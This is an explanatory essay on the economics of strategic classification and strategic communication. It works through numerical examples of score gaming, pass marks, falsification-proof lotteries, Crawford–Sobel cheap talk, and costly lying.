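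With separable costs, every applicant who needs to move would choose the accepted features with the lowest c₂, and moves if c₁(x) is close enough to that value. However complicated the published rule is, who gets in depends only on whether c₁(x) clears a single cut-off. Jury can therefore search over cut-offs, which is why Hardt and colleagues can offer a fast learning algorithm whose accuracy comes arbitrarily close to the best possible, even when the true classification is too complicated to learn efficiently.

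Other cost functions are much harder to handle. Applicants who start in different places may find different accepted features easiest to attain, so each set of features that Jury accepts lets in a different group of nearby applicants. Hardt and colleagues prove that even approximating the best accuracy is then NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) strengthens this result to cover local optima, which are rules that no small change would improve. No algorithm can always find one in polynomial time unless P = PLS, which would mean that a broad class of local-search problems can be solved quickly. These are worst-case results, so a typical lender's problem may still be tractable, but a designer who keeps making small improvements to a rule has no general guarantee of finishing in a reasonable time.

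Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They assumed costs that roughly reflected the revenue a spammer would lose by changing a message, for example by removing a link to malware. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers gamed only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong. The gaming was simulated, unlike in the Kenyan experiment.

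### The burden on qualified people

Early work on strategic classification judged a rule by its accuracy alone. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) also consider a rule's *social burden*, which they define as the average cost a qualified person would have to incur to be accepted. The table above shows this burden in the column of costs for qualified agents.

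They prove that any rule more accurate than the naive one also imposes a higher social burden, provided that looking more qualified always takes effort and looking less qualified takes none. Under the linear rule with hidden gaming ability, by contrast, the first cuts in the weight both improve accuracy and save agents effort.

Milli and colleagues recommend that designers consider marks between the naive one and the most accurate one. The example supports this, since moving the mark from 10 to 10.5 removes half the errors but imposes only an eighth of the burden of a mark of 11. A disaster relief agency might want such a compromise, because the people who most need aid may find it very hard to change their features, while false claims use up money needed elsewhere.

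The most accurate mark also relies on everyone gaming the score. An applicant at 10.5 who won't distort their score, or doesn't know how, fails when the mark is 11. Milli and colleagues suggest raising the mark gradually as people learn how the rule works. Self-published romance authors, for instance, learned to game Amazon's book recommendations by exchanging tips in private chat groups.

A designer needs less commitment to keep to a raised mark than to a low weight. When the mark is 11, every agent who shows exactly 11 is qualified, and nobody shows anything between 10 and 11, so the designer has no reason to change the rule afterwards. In the example, the designer has no reason to change any mark from 10.5 to 11, because at least half of the agents who have distorted to reach the mark are qualified. Milli and colleagues find a similar range of marks that the designer has no reason to change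 in their model, and prefer the lower ones, which burden qualified people less.

The burden may also fall unevenly. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 US credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. If each extra point costs everybody the same, raising the threshold by one point adds that cost for every creditworthy borrower below it. A larger share of creditworthy Black borrowers are below it, so the gap in average burden between the groups widens as the threshold rises. The size of the gap depends on the cost of a point. Milli and colleagues had no measurements of that cost, so they tried a range of assumed values.

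### When some people can game more cheaply

Raising the mark can't restore the classification if applicants differ in their ability to game the score. Suppose richer applicants to a college can afford test preparation and have a γ of 0.5, while poorer applicants have a γ of 0.125. With V still at 1, richer applicants can close a gap of 1 and poorer applicants a gap of only 0.5.

A mark of 10.5 sorts the poorer applicants correctly but admits unqualified richer ones between 9.5 and 10. Raising the mark to 11 sorts the richer applicants correctly but rejects qualified poorer ones between 10 and 10.5. If the two groups are equally large and evenly spread, every mark from 10.5 to 11 gives the same number of wrong decisions. Within that range, the designer can only choose how the errors are split between unqualified richer applicants who get in and qualified poorer applicants who don't.

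*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) finds the same pattern when the rule uses many features. The designer knows what gaming costs each of two groups but must use one rule for both, as the law often requires. The best such rule wrongly admits some members of the group with lower costs and wrongly excludes some members of the other.

Hu and colleagues show that subsidising the group with higher costs, an obvious remedy, can leave both groups worse off. The same can happen in the college example. Suppose the college minds a wrongful rejection slightly more than a wrongful admission, so it sets the mark at 10.5. It then subsidises test preparation until poorer applicants also have a γ of 0.5. Now that everyone can close a gap of 1, the college raises the mark to 11 and makes no mistakes.

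Richer applicants between 9.5 and 10 no longer get in, and those between 10 and 11 pay more. Poorer applicants lose too. One with a natural level of 10.25 used to pay 0.25 to reach the mark and now pays 0.56, despite the subsidy. Another at 10.5 used to get in without distortion and now pays 0.25. No poorer applicant gains, because the unqualified ones fail under either mark. Only the college benefits, as long as it loses less by funding the subsidy than it did through the errors.

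The harm comes from the college's response. If it had kept the mark at 10.5, the subsidy would have helped poorer applicants, including some unqualified ones.

### Committed standards for noisy tests

In these examples, agents know exactly what they need to do to pass. Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun, in *Testing under Information Manipulation*, by contrast study a noisy test, where preparation only improves the chance of a good result. For example, an airline may give psychological tests to pilots who apply for a job. Unfit candidates prepare to hide their problems, which makes the test less informative, but fit candidates also prepare, which makes it more informative.

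A manager who can commit to a standard may want one that differs from the statistically best standard for the results that candidates produce. If the main concern is to discourage unfit candidates from preparing, the right change depends on how many candidates are fit. When most are unfit, the statistically best standard is high, and the manager should raise it further so that unfit candidates have so little chance of passing that preparing seems pointless. When most are fit, the statistically best standard is low, and the manager should lower it further, because unfit candidates who will probably pass anyway have less reason to prepare. If encouraging fit candidates to prepare matters more, the manager should do the opposite in both cases.

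A tougher standard is therefore not always the right response to gaming. The US Food and Drug Administration designated some drugs as breakthroughs on early evidence, and approved a number of them even though later trials showed limited efficacy. Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun think their result fits these approvals, but the approvals could have other causes, such as pressure to make new treatments available quickly.

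The manager can often do better still by offering candidates a choice between taking the test and accepting a fixed chance of being hired without it. Suppose the job is worth 1 to an unfit candidate, who would spend 0.1 on preparation and then pass with probability 0.3, for a net gain of 0.2. A 20 per cent chance of the job without a test is worth the same to them. If unfit candidates accept it, the manager hires 20 per cent of them instead of 30 per cent, and nobody wastes effort hiding a problem. Fit candidates choose the test because they have a better chance of passing it.

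### Why the best rule may rely on distortion

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026), in *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, ask how to allocate prizes such as school places, green labels or public housing when people can falsify the scores that determine who gets them. The designer can choose any probability of awarding a prize at each score. In 2022 work on tests, they derived the best allocation rule for cases where each further unit of distortion costs no more than the last. Under that rule, some qualified agents distort their scores.

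Suppose each unit of distortion costs 1, natural levels are again spread evenly between 8 and 12, and giving a prize to an agent with natural level η is worth η − 10 to the designer. With the mark raised to 11, an agent at 10 is just willing to distort by the 1 needed to pass, but an agent at 9.9 is not willing to distort by 1.1. The allocation is perfect because distortion is costly. As with education in Spence's model, sending the same signal would cost less qualified agents more. A designer who cares only about who gets the prizes therefore has no reason to prevent the distortion.

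If distortion costs less, the designer may be unable to raise the mark far enough. Suppose a unit of distortion costs only a third and the highest possible score is 12. Keeping out everyone below 10 would require a mark of 13, and a mark of 12 lets in agents from 9 upwards.

The best rule then awards the prize with certainty at a score of 12 and with a smaller chance at lower scores. The chance is 0 at 9 and rises by a third per unit. An agent at 9.5 has a one-in-six chance without distorting. Distorting to 12 would secure the prize but cost 5/6, leaving the same net gain of 1/6. Unqualified agents between 9 and 10 are therefore willing to stay where they are, for much the same reason that unfit pilots accept a small chance of a job. Qualified agents are also indifferent, and the rule works best if they all distort to 12.

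### The price of honesty

A rule is *falsification-proof* if no agent can gain by distorting their score. Moving from one score to another must therefore never raise the chance of a prize by more than the move costs. A pass mark always breaks this condition, because the chance jumps from 0 to 1 at a single score.

When a unit of distortion costs 1, the best falsification-proof rule is a lottery in which the chance of a prize rises steadily from 0 at 9.5 to 1 at 10.5. An agent at 10 has an even chance of the prize without any distortion. Under the raised mark, the same agent would get the prize, but the distortion would cost as much as the prize is worth. The lottery gives the wrong outcome to about one agent in sixteen, but these agents are all within half a unit of 10, so the mistakes matter little to the designer.

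| Cost per unit of distortion | Rule | Designer's payoff | Agents' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best allocation | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| 1 | Falsification-proof | 0.490 | 0.500 |
| 1/3 | Best allocation | 0.486 | 0.375 |
| 1/3 | Falsification-proof | 0.406 | 0.500 |

The designer loses 2 per cent when distortion is difficult and 16 per cent when it is easy, because the chance of a prize then has to rise more slowly. Agents gain a third in both cases.

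Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that if further units of distortion never cost more than earlier ones, agents are better off under the falsification-proof rule whatever their natural level. When further units cost less, agents can gain even more relative to what the designer loses. In one of their examples, at the point where agents gain most, the designer loses 6.25 per cent and agents gain 144 per cent.

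The designer may also care about the distortion itself. After German transplant centres manipulated the waiting list for livers, organ donation fell by 20 to 40 per cent. In the example where a unit of distortion costs 1, the lottery beats the raised mark once the designer counts each unit agents spend on distortion as a loss of more than a twelfth of a unit. If the designer counts it as a full unit, no other rule beats the lottery.

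### Why quadratic costs rule out honesty

These results depend on the first unit of distortion having a high cost. With the quadratic cost used for linear scores, the best falsification-proof rule ignores the score. It gives everyone a prize if the average agent is worth giving one to, and gives nobody one otherwise.

Suppose a distortion of d costs d², which is the quadratic cost when γ is 0.5. Moving from 10 to 11 then costs 1, but a designer who wants no distortion can't let the chance of a prize rise from 0 to 1 over that range. A distortion of 0.1 costs only 0.01, so the chance can rise by at most 0.01 over each tenth of a unit, or 0.1 in total. Dividing the range into hundredths lowers that limit to 0.01, and finer divisions bring it towards zero. Quadratic costs limit how far each agent goes, but a designer who wants to prevent all distortion has to ignore the feature.

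Penalties can change this. Suppose an agent who distorts by d is caught with probability πd and then fined φ₀ + φd. The expected fine is πφ₀d + πφd². If the fine has no fixed part, only the quadratic term remains and honesty again requires a flat rule. With a fixed part, the chance of a prize can safely rise by πφ₀ per unit. For example, if π = 0.25 and φ₀ = 2, it can rise from 0 to 1 over two units.

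In an earlier version of the paper, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2025) allow gaming to be harder for some people than for others with the same natural level. The chance of a prize must then rise slowly enough with the score to deter the people who find gaming easiest, and this changes everyone else's chances too. The designer makes more mistakes than if everybody found gaming difficult, but people with the same natural level have the same chance of a prize. Raising the pass mark doesn't give the richer and poorer college applicants this equal chance.

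The 2025 version also shows that a certifier that only issues information about agents, without controlling the final decision, can achieve the same allocation. Falsification-proof rules therefore depend less on commitment than the low weights that Frankel and Kartik recommend, though the certifier must still follow its own rule for issuing certificates.

### A fixed number of places

When a college admits the top half of its applicants, competition for places sets the pass mark, so the college doesn't have to work out how far to raise it. If natural levels are spread evenly from 8 to 12 and γ is 0.5 for everyone, a mark of 10 would let in three-quarters of the applicants. Competition pushes the mark up to 11, where exactly half get in. They are the same people who would have got in without gaming, but those with natural levels between 10 and 11 had to game the test to keep their places.

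If half the applicants are poorer and have a γ of 0.125, the mark settles at 10.75. Richer applicants between 9.75 and 10 then take places from poorer ones between 10 and 10.25. Perez-Richet and Skreta cite a similar case from a study of school choice, in which families that gamed the priority rules, for example with false addresses, got better places at the expense of those that didn't.

### When cleaning up a metric increases gaming

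A designer could also try to make the metric harder to game, perhaps by replacing some exam questions that reward coaching. Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, find that this can increase gaming when evaluations set prices, such as wages or interest rates, but always reduces average gaming when they assign a fixed number of places by rank.

The difference arises because market prices respond more strongly to a trusted metric. Cleaning up the metric makes a unit of gaming move it less, but each unit of movement then changes the price more. If gaming causes most of the variation in the metric, the price response at first grows faster than the effect of gaming on the metric shrinks.

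A small model, simpler than Gans and Kominers' own, shows both effects. In it, the metric equals an agent's quality plus λ times the sum of their flair for exams and their gaming effort. The *exposure* λ is how far the metric moves for each unit of flair or effort. Quality has a standard deviation of 1. Flair is hidden, unrelated to quality, and has a standard deviation of 3. Effort has the usual quadratic cost, and agents choose it before they know their own quality or flair, so they all choose the same amount and employers can subtract its effect.

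Employers pay each agent their expected quality given the metric. The weight they put on it is 1/(1 + 9λ²), as in a regression, so a unit of effort raises the wage by:

λ/(1 + 9λ²)

Now suppose that a college instead admits the top half by rank. Its rule doesn't depend on how well the metric predicts quality. A unit of effort matters only if it lifts an applicant past the cut-off, and the chance of this depends on how closely applicants are bunched there. If quality and flair are normally distributed and a place is worth about 2.5, the gain from a small amount of effort is roughly this much per unit:

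λ/√(1 + 9λ²)

| Exposure λ | Weight employers put on the metric | Gain per unit of effort, wages | Gain per unit of effort, ranked places | Unexplained share, wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Halving exposure from 1 to 0.5 triples the weight that employers put on the metric. Agents therefore put about 50% more effort into gaming, and their costs more than double. Gaming for wages peaks at an exposure of a third, where flair and quality contribute equally to the variation in the metric, and falls if exposure is reduced further.

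Under ranking, cleaning up the metric also brings applicants closer together, so a given rise in the metric lifts an applicant past more rivals. This raises the incentive to game, but always by less than the fall in exposure lowers it, so the incentive keeps falling as the metric is cleaned up.

In this example, employers get better information even though agents game more. Halving exposure lowers the unexplained share from 0.90 to 0.69, because hidden flair adds less error. Employers who care only about accuracy should welcome the change, even though agents waste more effort. They could prevent the extra waste by committing to keep the weight at 0.10. The incentive to game would then halve instead of rising, but the unexplained share would fall only to 0.83.

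## Free messages from a sender with partly different preferences

In the models so far, distorting a feature was costly, which limited how far agents went. A manager who asks head office for a budget may only have to name a figure. If naming a higher figure costs nothing and head office can't check it, the only limit on exaggeration is how much money the manager actually wants.

By 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling had noted that free messages work very differently between people who want the same thing than between people who want opposite things. According to *Lecture 4* of an MIT economics course (Wolitzky, 2024), interest in the cases between these extremes led to *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which sets out the standard model of cheap talk.

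In the most widely used version of the cheap-talk model, the sender knows a number θ. The receiver knows only that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action. The receiver wants the action to equal θ, while the sender wants it to equal θ + b, where b is the *preference bias*. Each loses the square of the distance between the action and their own ideal. The receiver knows b but can't commit in advance to a rule for responding to messages, so they choose whatever action looks best given the message.

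Suppose a project needs a budget of θ million dollars, and the manager wants $80,000 more than that. The bias b is then 0.08.

### Why vague claims are credible and precise ones are not

If head office believed every figure, a manager who needed $300,000 would ask for $380,000. Head office could subtract $80,000 from every request, but the manager would then ask for $460,000. A sender with free messages adds back whatever the receiver subtracts. Subtracting a constant works better on scores that are costly to game, where lowering the intercept doesn't change how much agents distort.

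Managers would still report honestly if budgets came only in steps of $250,000. A manager who needed $250,000 would want $330,000, but would rather get $250,000 than $500,000. Wolitzky points out that this honesty depends on the steps, because the sender can't exaggerate by just a little. Senders stop being honest once the bias is more than half a step.

Vague messages limit the manager to a few widely spaced budgets. Suppose the manager says only whether the need is "small" or "large", with the boundary at $340,000. Head office responds with the midpoint of each range, which is $170,000 for "small" and $670,000 for "large". A manager who needs $300,000 wants $380,000. Saying "small" brings $210,000 too little and saying "large" brings $290,000 too much, so the manager tells the truth. A manager who needs exactly $340,000 wants $420,000, which is halfway between the two budgets. Managers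 who need more than $340,000 prefer to say "large".

### The length of each interval

The same reasoning gives the boundaries for any number of intervals. Take a boundary t between an interval of length L and the next one up, of length L′. The receiver's actions are the two midpoints, t − L/2 and t + L′/2. A sender whose θ is exactly t wants t + b and must be indifferent between the two actions, because otherwise senders just to one side of t would switch messages. The two distances must therefore be equal:

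b + L/2 = L′/2 − b

L′ = L + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one before. If there are N intervals and the first has length L₁, the lengths add up to the whole range when:

N·L₁ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1

The first interval must have a positive length, so N can be at most the largest whole number for which 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. When b is 0.08, this expression is 0.96 for three intervals and 1.92 for four, so there can be at most three intervals.

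| Range of θ | Length | Receiver's action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| 0.013 to 0.347 | 0.333 | 0.180 |
| 0.347 to 1 | 0.653 | 0.673 |

Messages are vaguer for higher values of θ because the sender is tempted only to overstate θ. A higher interval has to be long enough that senders just below it find its midpoint too high.

Crawford and Sobel prove that every equilibrium has this interval form, for a wide range of preferences and distributions. The main step is simple with squared losses. For any two actions that the receiver chooses in equilibrium, the sender who is indifferent between them has an ideal at their midpoint, so that sender's θ is b below the midpoint. Only senders with a lower θ prefer the lower action. That action is an average of their θ values, so it can't be above the indifferent sender's θ. The two actions must therefore be at least 2b apart. Only a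 limited number of actions fit between 0 and 1 with that spacing, but full honesty would require a different action for every θ.

### How much information gets through

In an interval of length L, the receiver's mean squared error is L²/12. A fraction L of all cases fall in that interval, so it adds L³/12 to the receiver's loss. Adding this up over N intervals whose lengths rise in steps of 4b gives:

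receiver's loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is the loss from N equal intervals, and the second is the extra loss because the intervals are unequal. The variance of θ is 1/12, so multiplying by 12 gives:

unexplained share = 1/N² + 4b²(N² − 1)

| Preference bias b | Largest number of intervals | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.04 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.16 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.32 |
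| 0.12 | 2 | 0.42 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

With the largest possible number of intervals, the unexplained share is never more than 4b and is usually close to it. Once b reaches 1/4, the sender conveys nothing, because a second interval would have to be longer than the first by the whole range. For example, a manager with this bias whose project needs nothing wants $250,000. Head office provides $500,000 when it has no information, which is as good for the manager as getting nothing, so the manager gains nothing by making even the lowest claim.

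The bias matters only relative to the range of θ. If projects could need anything up to $10 million, a manager who wanted $250,000 too much would have a b of only 0.025. Four intervals would then be possible, and the unexplained share would be 0.10.

Receivers allow for the sender's temptation to exaggerate, so the average action equals the average θ and the sender gains nothing on average from the temptation. The sender's expected loss is therefore the receiver's loss plus b². *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), which uses the model to test language models, calculates the sender's loss when b is 0.08. It would be 0.0064 if the sender always revealed θ, but it is 0.0327 with three intervals and 0.0897 with no communication. Both sides would therefore benefit if the sender could promise in advance to tell the truth, but once the sender knows θ, they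 have a reason to break the promise.

These limits apply to one sender who sends one message directly. *Noisy talk* finds that a small amount of random error in transmission can help both sides for almost every level of bias. A second informed sender can help even more. Suppose head office asks two managers who both know θ and want $80,000 too much, and gives them nothing if their figures differ. Neither can gain by exaggerating alone, so both may as well tell the truth. Wolitzky describes threats of this kind but doesn't consider them especially realistic. The threat in this example would also punish managers who honestly arrived at slightly different figures.

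### Choosing between equilibria

When b is 0.08, the model also has an equilibrium with two intervals and one with a single interval. Economists call the single-interval one a *babbling equilibrium*. If head office ignores all messages, the manager may as well send them at random, and if the messages are random, head office is right to ignore them. Every cheap-talk game has such an equilibrium.

By Crawford and Sobel's general theorem, an equilibrium exists for every number of intervals from one up to the maximum. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (2021) repaired errors in the original proof, but the theorem was correct.

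Economists usually assume that people will play the equilibrium with the most intervals. Before the sender learns θ, both sides prefer it, because their expected losses differ only by b². After learning θ, some senders prefer a different one. A manager who needs $420,000 wants $500,000 and would get it under babbling, but would get $673,000 in the three-interval equilibrium.

In *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) therefore look for a better reason to expect the most informative equilibrium. They suggest keeping only equilibria in which the sender with the lowest θ would not prefer to reveal it, a condition they call *no incentive to separate*. A manager whose project needs nothing still wants $80,000. If they revealed that the project needs nothing, they would get nothing, which is $80,000 less than they want.

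| Number of intervals | Budget for a project that needs nothing | Distance from the $80,000 wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $420,000 |
| 2 | $170,000 | $90,000 |
| 3 | $6,667 | $73,333 |

The manager would rather not reveal the truth only when there are three intervals. More generally, the sender with the lowest θ wants to reveal it when the first interval is longer than 4b, which is also when there is room for another interval. The condition therefore selects the largest number of intervals possible at any level of bias.

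It seems reasonable for head office to believe a manager who admits to needing nothing, since managers usually want to appear to need more. Chen and colleagues also consider a sender who can prove that θ is no higher than claimed. A manager might do this by showing a supplier's binding offer to do the work cheaply. When the sender can provide such proof, every equilibrium that fails the condition is eliminated and the others remain.

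Letting managers prove instead that they needed at least a certain amount would have a much larger effect. The manager who needed $1 million would prove it. The manager with the next highest need would then have a reason to prove theirs, and so on until everyone had revealed θ.

A small amount of honesty also supports the condition. Chen and colleagues suppose that a few senders always tell the truth and a few receivers always believe the message, or that lying slightly lowers the sender's payoff. As these departures from pure cheap talk shrink to nothing, the equilibria approach one that satisfies the condition. This argument covers only equilibria in which senders with a higher θ send higher messages. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues need a similar restriction in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (2022) to show that players who keep responding optimally to each other reach the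 most informative equilibrium.

In the budget example, head office does almost as well with two intervals as with three, since the unexplained share is 0.327 with two and 0.316 with three. Having any informative communication matters much more, because babbling leaves everything unexplained.

### Limited and unlimited conflict

The manager and head office disagree only partly. If the project turns out to need $300,000 more, both want a budget $300,000 higher, and the manager still wants $80,000 more than head office does. A manager who needs $100,000 would rather have $180,000 than $1 million. Because some managers don't want a large budget, head office can believe a claim that the need is small.

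Free messages from a borrower who wants the highest possible credit score give the lender no information. Chen and colleagues note that babbling is then the only possible outcome in the one-dimensional game.

Like a borrower, a manager with a bias b of 0.25 or more conveys nothing, but reducing that bias far enough would improve communication. Making borrowers care less about the score would not help, because even a slight preference for a higher score makes every borrower send the same free message.

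### When a sender who always wants more can be believed

A sender who always wants more can still be credible about comparisons. In an example based on Chakraborty and Harbaugh's *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, a seller has two goods, earns the same profit on each, and is the only one who knows what each is worth to the buyer. The buyer will take at most one of them and has an alternative whose value only the buyer knows. Each good and the alternative are equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to the buyer.

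The chance of a sale equals the expected value of the good on offer. This chance is 1/2 if the seller says nothing and rises to 2/3 if the seller truthfully says which good is better, because the buyer then expects that good to be worth 2/3. The seller has no reason to lie because recommending either good gives the same chance of a sale.

When profits on the two goods differ, the seller has to apply a stricter test before recommending the less profitable one. Suppose the seller earns $11 on the first good and $12 on the second. In one equilibrium, the seller recommends the first good only when it is worth at least twice as much to the buyer as the second. A recommendation of the first good is therefore stronger evidence, and leads to a sale 66.7 per cent of the time, compared with 61.1 per cent for the second. The seller expects to earn $7.33 from either recommendation.

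Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that, under very general conditions, a sender can make credible comparisons when there are at least two dimensions and the sender's preferences don't depend on the facts. With two dimensions, the two values can be plotted as a point in a square, and a line through a fixed point inside the square divides it in two. The sender reveals only which side of the line the values are on. Turning the line by 180 degrees swaps its two sides, so the sender's gain from claiming the first side instead of the second changes sign. If the gain changes smoothly as the line turns, it must be zero at some angle, where the sender has no reason to lie.

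Sometimes the sender would rather not reveal how two qualities compare. For example, a job applicant who has to be good enough at two skills might rather have an employer think them average at both than learn which is weaker.

Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) study the same kind of sender but allow a wider range of decisions. Suppose one of two funds, A or B, is a good investment. Each is equally likely to be the good one, and an adviser knows which it is. The adviser earns a commission of 1 if the client buys A, 2 if the client buys B, and nothing otherwise. The client buys a fund only if it is at least 75 per cent likely to be the good one, so with no information the client buys neither.

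The adviser can't be fully honest, because if the client believed every recommendation, the adviser would always say that fund B was good. But the adviser can recommend B whenever it is good and also a third of the time when A is good. A recommendation of B is then right 75 per cent of the time, which leaves the client indifferent about following it, and the client does so half the time. The adviser therefore expects a commission of 1 from either recommendation and has no reason to change.

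The adviser becomes credible by making the more profitable recommendation less reliable. An earlier version of the paper, *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (2018), describes a general method for this. The sender starts with a way of revealing information that gives at least a certain payoff after every message, as honesty does here with a payoff of at least 1. The sender then makes the messages that give more less informative, until all messages give the same payoff. An adviser who could commit to a way of recommending funds could earn more, 5/3 on average, because a client who always followed the 75 per cent recommendation would pay a commission of 2 each time.

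### How fragile these equilibria are

The seller and the adviser are honest only because they are exactly indifferent between messages. *Robust Communication* (2025) notes that this gives them no positive incentive to be honest. Suppose the seller has a slight reason to clear stock of one good, unknown to the buyer and unrelated to the good's value. The seller's recommendation would then depend on the stock, and the buyer would learn nothing about which good was better. A slight preference for giving good advice would have the opposite effect. Wolitzky considers it an open question whether these equilibria are robust.

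Levy and Razin's *Multidimensional Cheap Talk* reaches a similar conclusion for senders whose ideal actions depend on the facts. With several dimensions, informative equilibria can exist however large the conflict is, but if the conflict is large enough, they depend on assumptions that hold only by coincidence.

Even a perfectly stable comparison wouldn't help a designer who makes a single decision equal to an agent's expected quality. Agents who always want a higher decision will send two different messages only if both lead to the same decision, so the designer's estimate of quality must be the same after either one. For example, an applicant could credibly tell a college whether they were better at maths or languages, but this wouldn't help a college that only wanted to know their overall ability.

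## Messages that cost something to falsify

A manager who exaggerates a budget request may have to invent suppliers' quotes, and risks a penalty if an auditor checks them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds such costs to the cheap-talk game. These costs can also include the time spent manipulating accounts and a dislike of lying, which experiments have found even where lying carries no penalty.

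A sender who knows θ and sends message m now pays c(m − θ)², where c is the *lying cost*. The payment is zero for a truthful message, and each further unit of exaggeration adds more to it than the last. A cost of this shape would arise if auditors checked a fixed share of requests and the fine rose with the square of the exaggeration. The rest of the game, including the squared losses, stays the same. The receiver wants the action to equal θ, and the sender wants it to equal θ + b.

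### Inflated claims that fool nobody

The algebra is simplest when θ can be any number, including a negative one for a department with money to hand back, and the sender can claim any number too. Suppose every sender adds the same amount to the truth and the receiver subtracts it, so that the action equals θ. A sender who raises the claim slightly then raises the action by the same amount. Since the action is b below the sender's ideal, this brings a gain of 2b per unit. Extending a lie of size i costs 2ci per unit. The sender stops where the two are equal:

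m = θ + b/c

The receiver subtracts b/c and learns θ exactly, so the unexplained share is zero. The lie deceives no one, but each sender still loses c(b/c)², or b²/c, by telling it.

With a bias b of 0.08 and a lying cost c of 0.5, inflation is 0.16. A manager who needs $300,000 asks for $460,000 and gets $300,000. The lie costs 0.0128, in the same units as the squared losses. A manager who asked for $300,000 would avoid that cost but get only $140,000, because head office would still subtract $160,000. The manager's total loss would rise from 0.0192 to 0.0576.

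This is the scoring model's formula d = βγ in another form. The lying cost corresponds to a gaming ability of 1/(2c), and the sender's marginal gain of 2b corresponds to the weight. The receiver can subtract the distortion because all senders have the same b and c. If either varied and was hidden, the receiver could not subtract the right amount for each sender, just as when gaming ability is hidden.

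Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) prove in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* that a fully revealing equilibrium exists for a much wider range of preferences and costs if θ and the claims have no upper limit. It need not be the only equilibrium, but they argue that less informative ones can depend on implausible reactions to unexpected messages.

### Why cheaper lies waste more

If c falls from 0.5 to 0.05, inflation rises from 0.16 to 1.6 and its cost rises from 0.0128 to 0.128. The manager who needs $300,000 now asks for $1.9 million. The sender inflates the message until the marginal cost of inflation reaches 2b. When c is a tenth as large, inflation must be ten times as large to reach that point. The total cost is c times the square of the inflation, so it also rises tenfold.

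Senders would therefore like lying to be costly. The receiver is indifferent among positive values of c, because the message fully reveals θ at all of them. As c approaches zero, inflation and waste grow without limit, but the information drops only when c reaches zero. Exaggerating further then adds no cost, however large the lie already is, so the game is cheap talk again and the sender can convey only which interval θ is in.

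The waste is finite if θ has a lower bound. A manager whose project needs nothing can't be mistaken for someone who needs less, so has no reason to exaggerate. Inflation therefore starts at zero and rises towards b/c as θ increases. Near the lower bound, managers exaggerate only a little, so exaggerating slightly more adds little cost. Claims must rise steeply with θ there, so that a larger claim brings only a slightly larger budget and managers don't gain by exaggerating more.

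The table compares the two cases for a bias of 0.08. The last two columns come from solving Kartik and colleagues' equation for needs spread evenly from 0 to 1, with no limit on claims.

| Lying cost c | Inflation, θ unlimited | Cost to sender | Inflation at θ = 1, with a floor at 0 | Average cost, with a floor at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.0128 | 0.16 | 0.011 |
| 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.128 | 1.19 | 0.043 |
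| 0.005 | 16 | 1.28 | 5.0 | 0.066 |

With the floor, the average cost approaches 0.08 as c shrinks. The receiver learns everything, but the sender would still prefer free messages. When c is 0.05, the sender's total loss averages 0.049, compared with 0.033 in the best cheap-talk equilibrium.

### When there is a highest possible claim

Now suppose needs run from 0 to $1 million and the request form accepts nothing above $1 million. Full revelation would require every manager who needs more than zero to exaggerate, but a manager who needs $1 million can't. Kartik proves that full revelation is impossible at any lying cost, as long as managers with higher needs never make lower claims. In the equilibria he studies, managers with low needs reveal them through inflated claims, while those with high needs all claim the maximum.

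When c is 0.5 and b is 0.08, the dividing line is at about $806,000. A manager who needs exactly that much can claim $966,000 and receive $806,000, or claim $1 million and receive $903,000, the average need of those who claim the maximum. The larger budget is closer to what the manager wants, but the added cost of the larger lie cancels that benefit.

| Lying cost c | Needs that managers reveal exactly | Groups claiming the maximum | Unexplained share | Average lying cost |
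|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Below $806,000 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| 0.05 | Below $224,000 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.011 |
| 0.001 | None | 3 | 0.32 | 0.0003 |
| 0 | None | 3 | 0.32 | 0 |

These figures come from solving Kartik's conditions. In the second row, all managers who need more than $224,000 ask for $1 million. Those who need less than $452,000 distinguish themselves from those who need more by adding a remark that carries no penalty, such as calling the project "useful" or "essential". When c is 0.001, every manager asks for the maximum, and the remarks sort them into the same three intervals as in cheap talk.

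With a ceiling on claims, no lie can exceed $1 million, so none can cost more than c. As lying becomes cheaper, the waste disappears and information declines gradually to the cheap-talk level. Information drops suddenly at zero cost only if claims can grow without limit.

Lying costs can also make communication possible when the bias is large. Without a lying cost, a manager with a bias of 0.25 or more conveys no information. With a lying cost of c, communication fails completely only if the bias is at least c + 0.25. For example, when c is 0.5, a manager with a bias of 0.7 still conveys some information.

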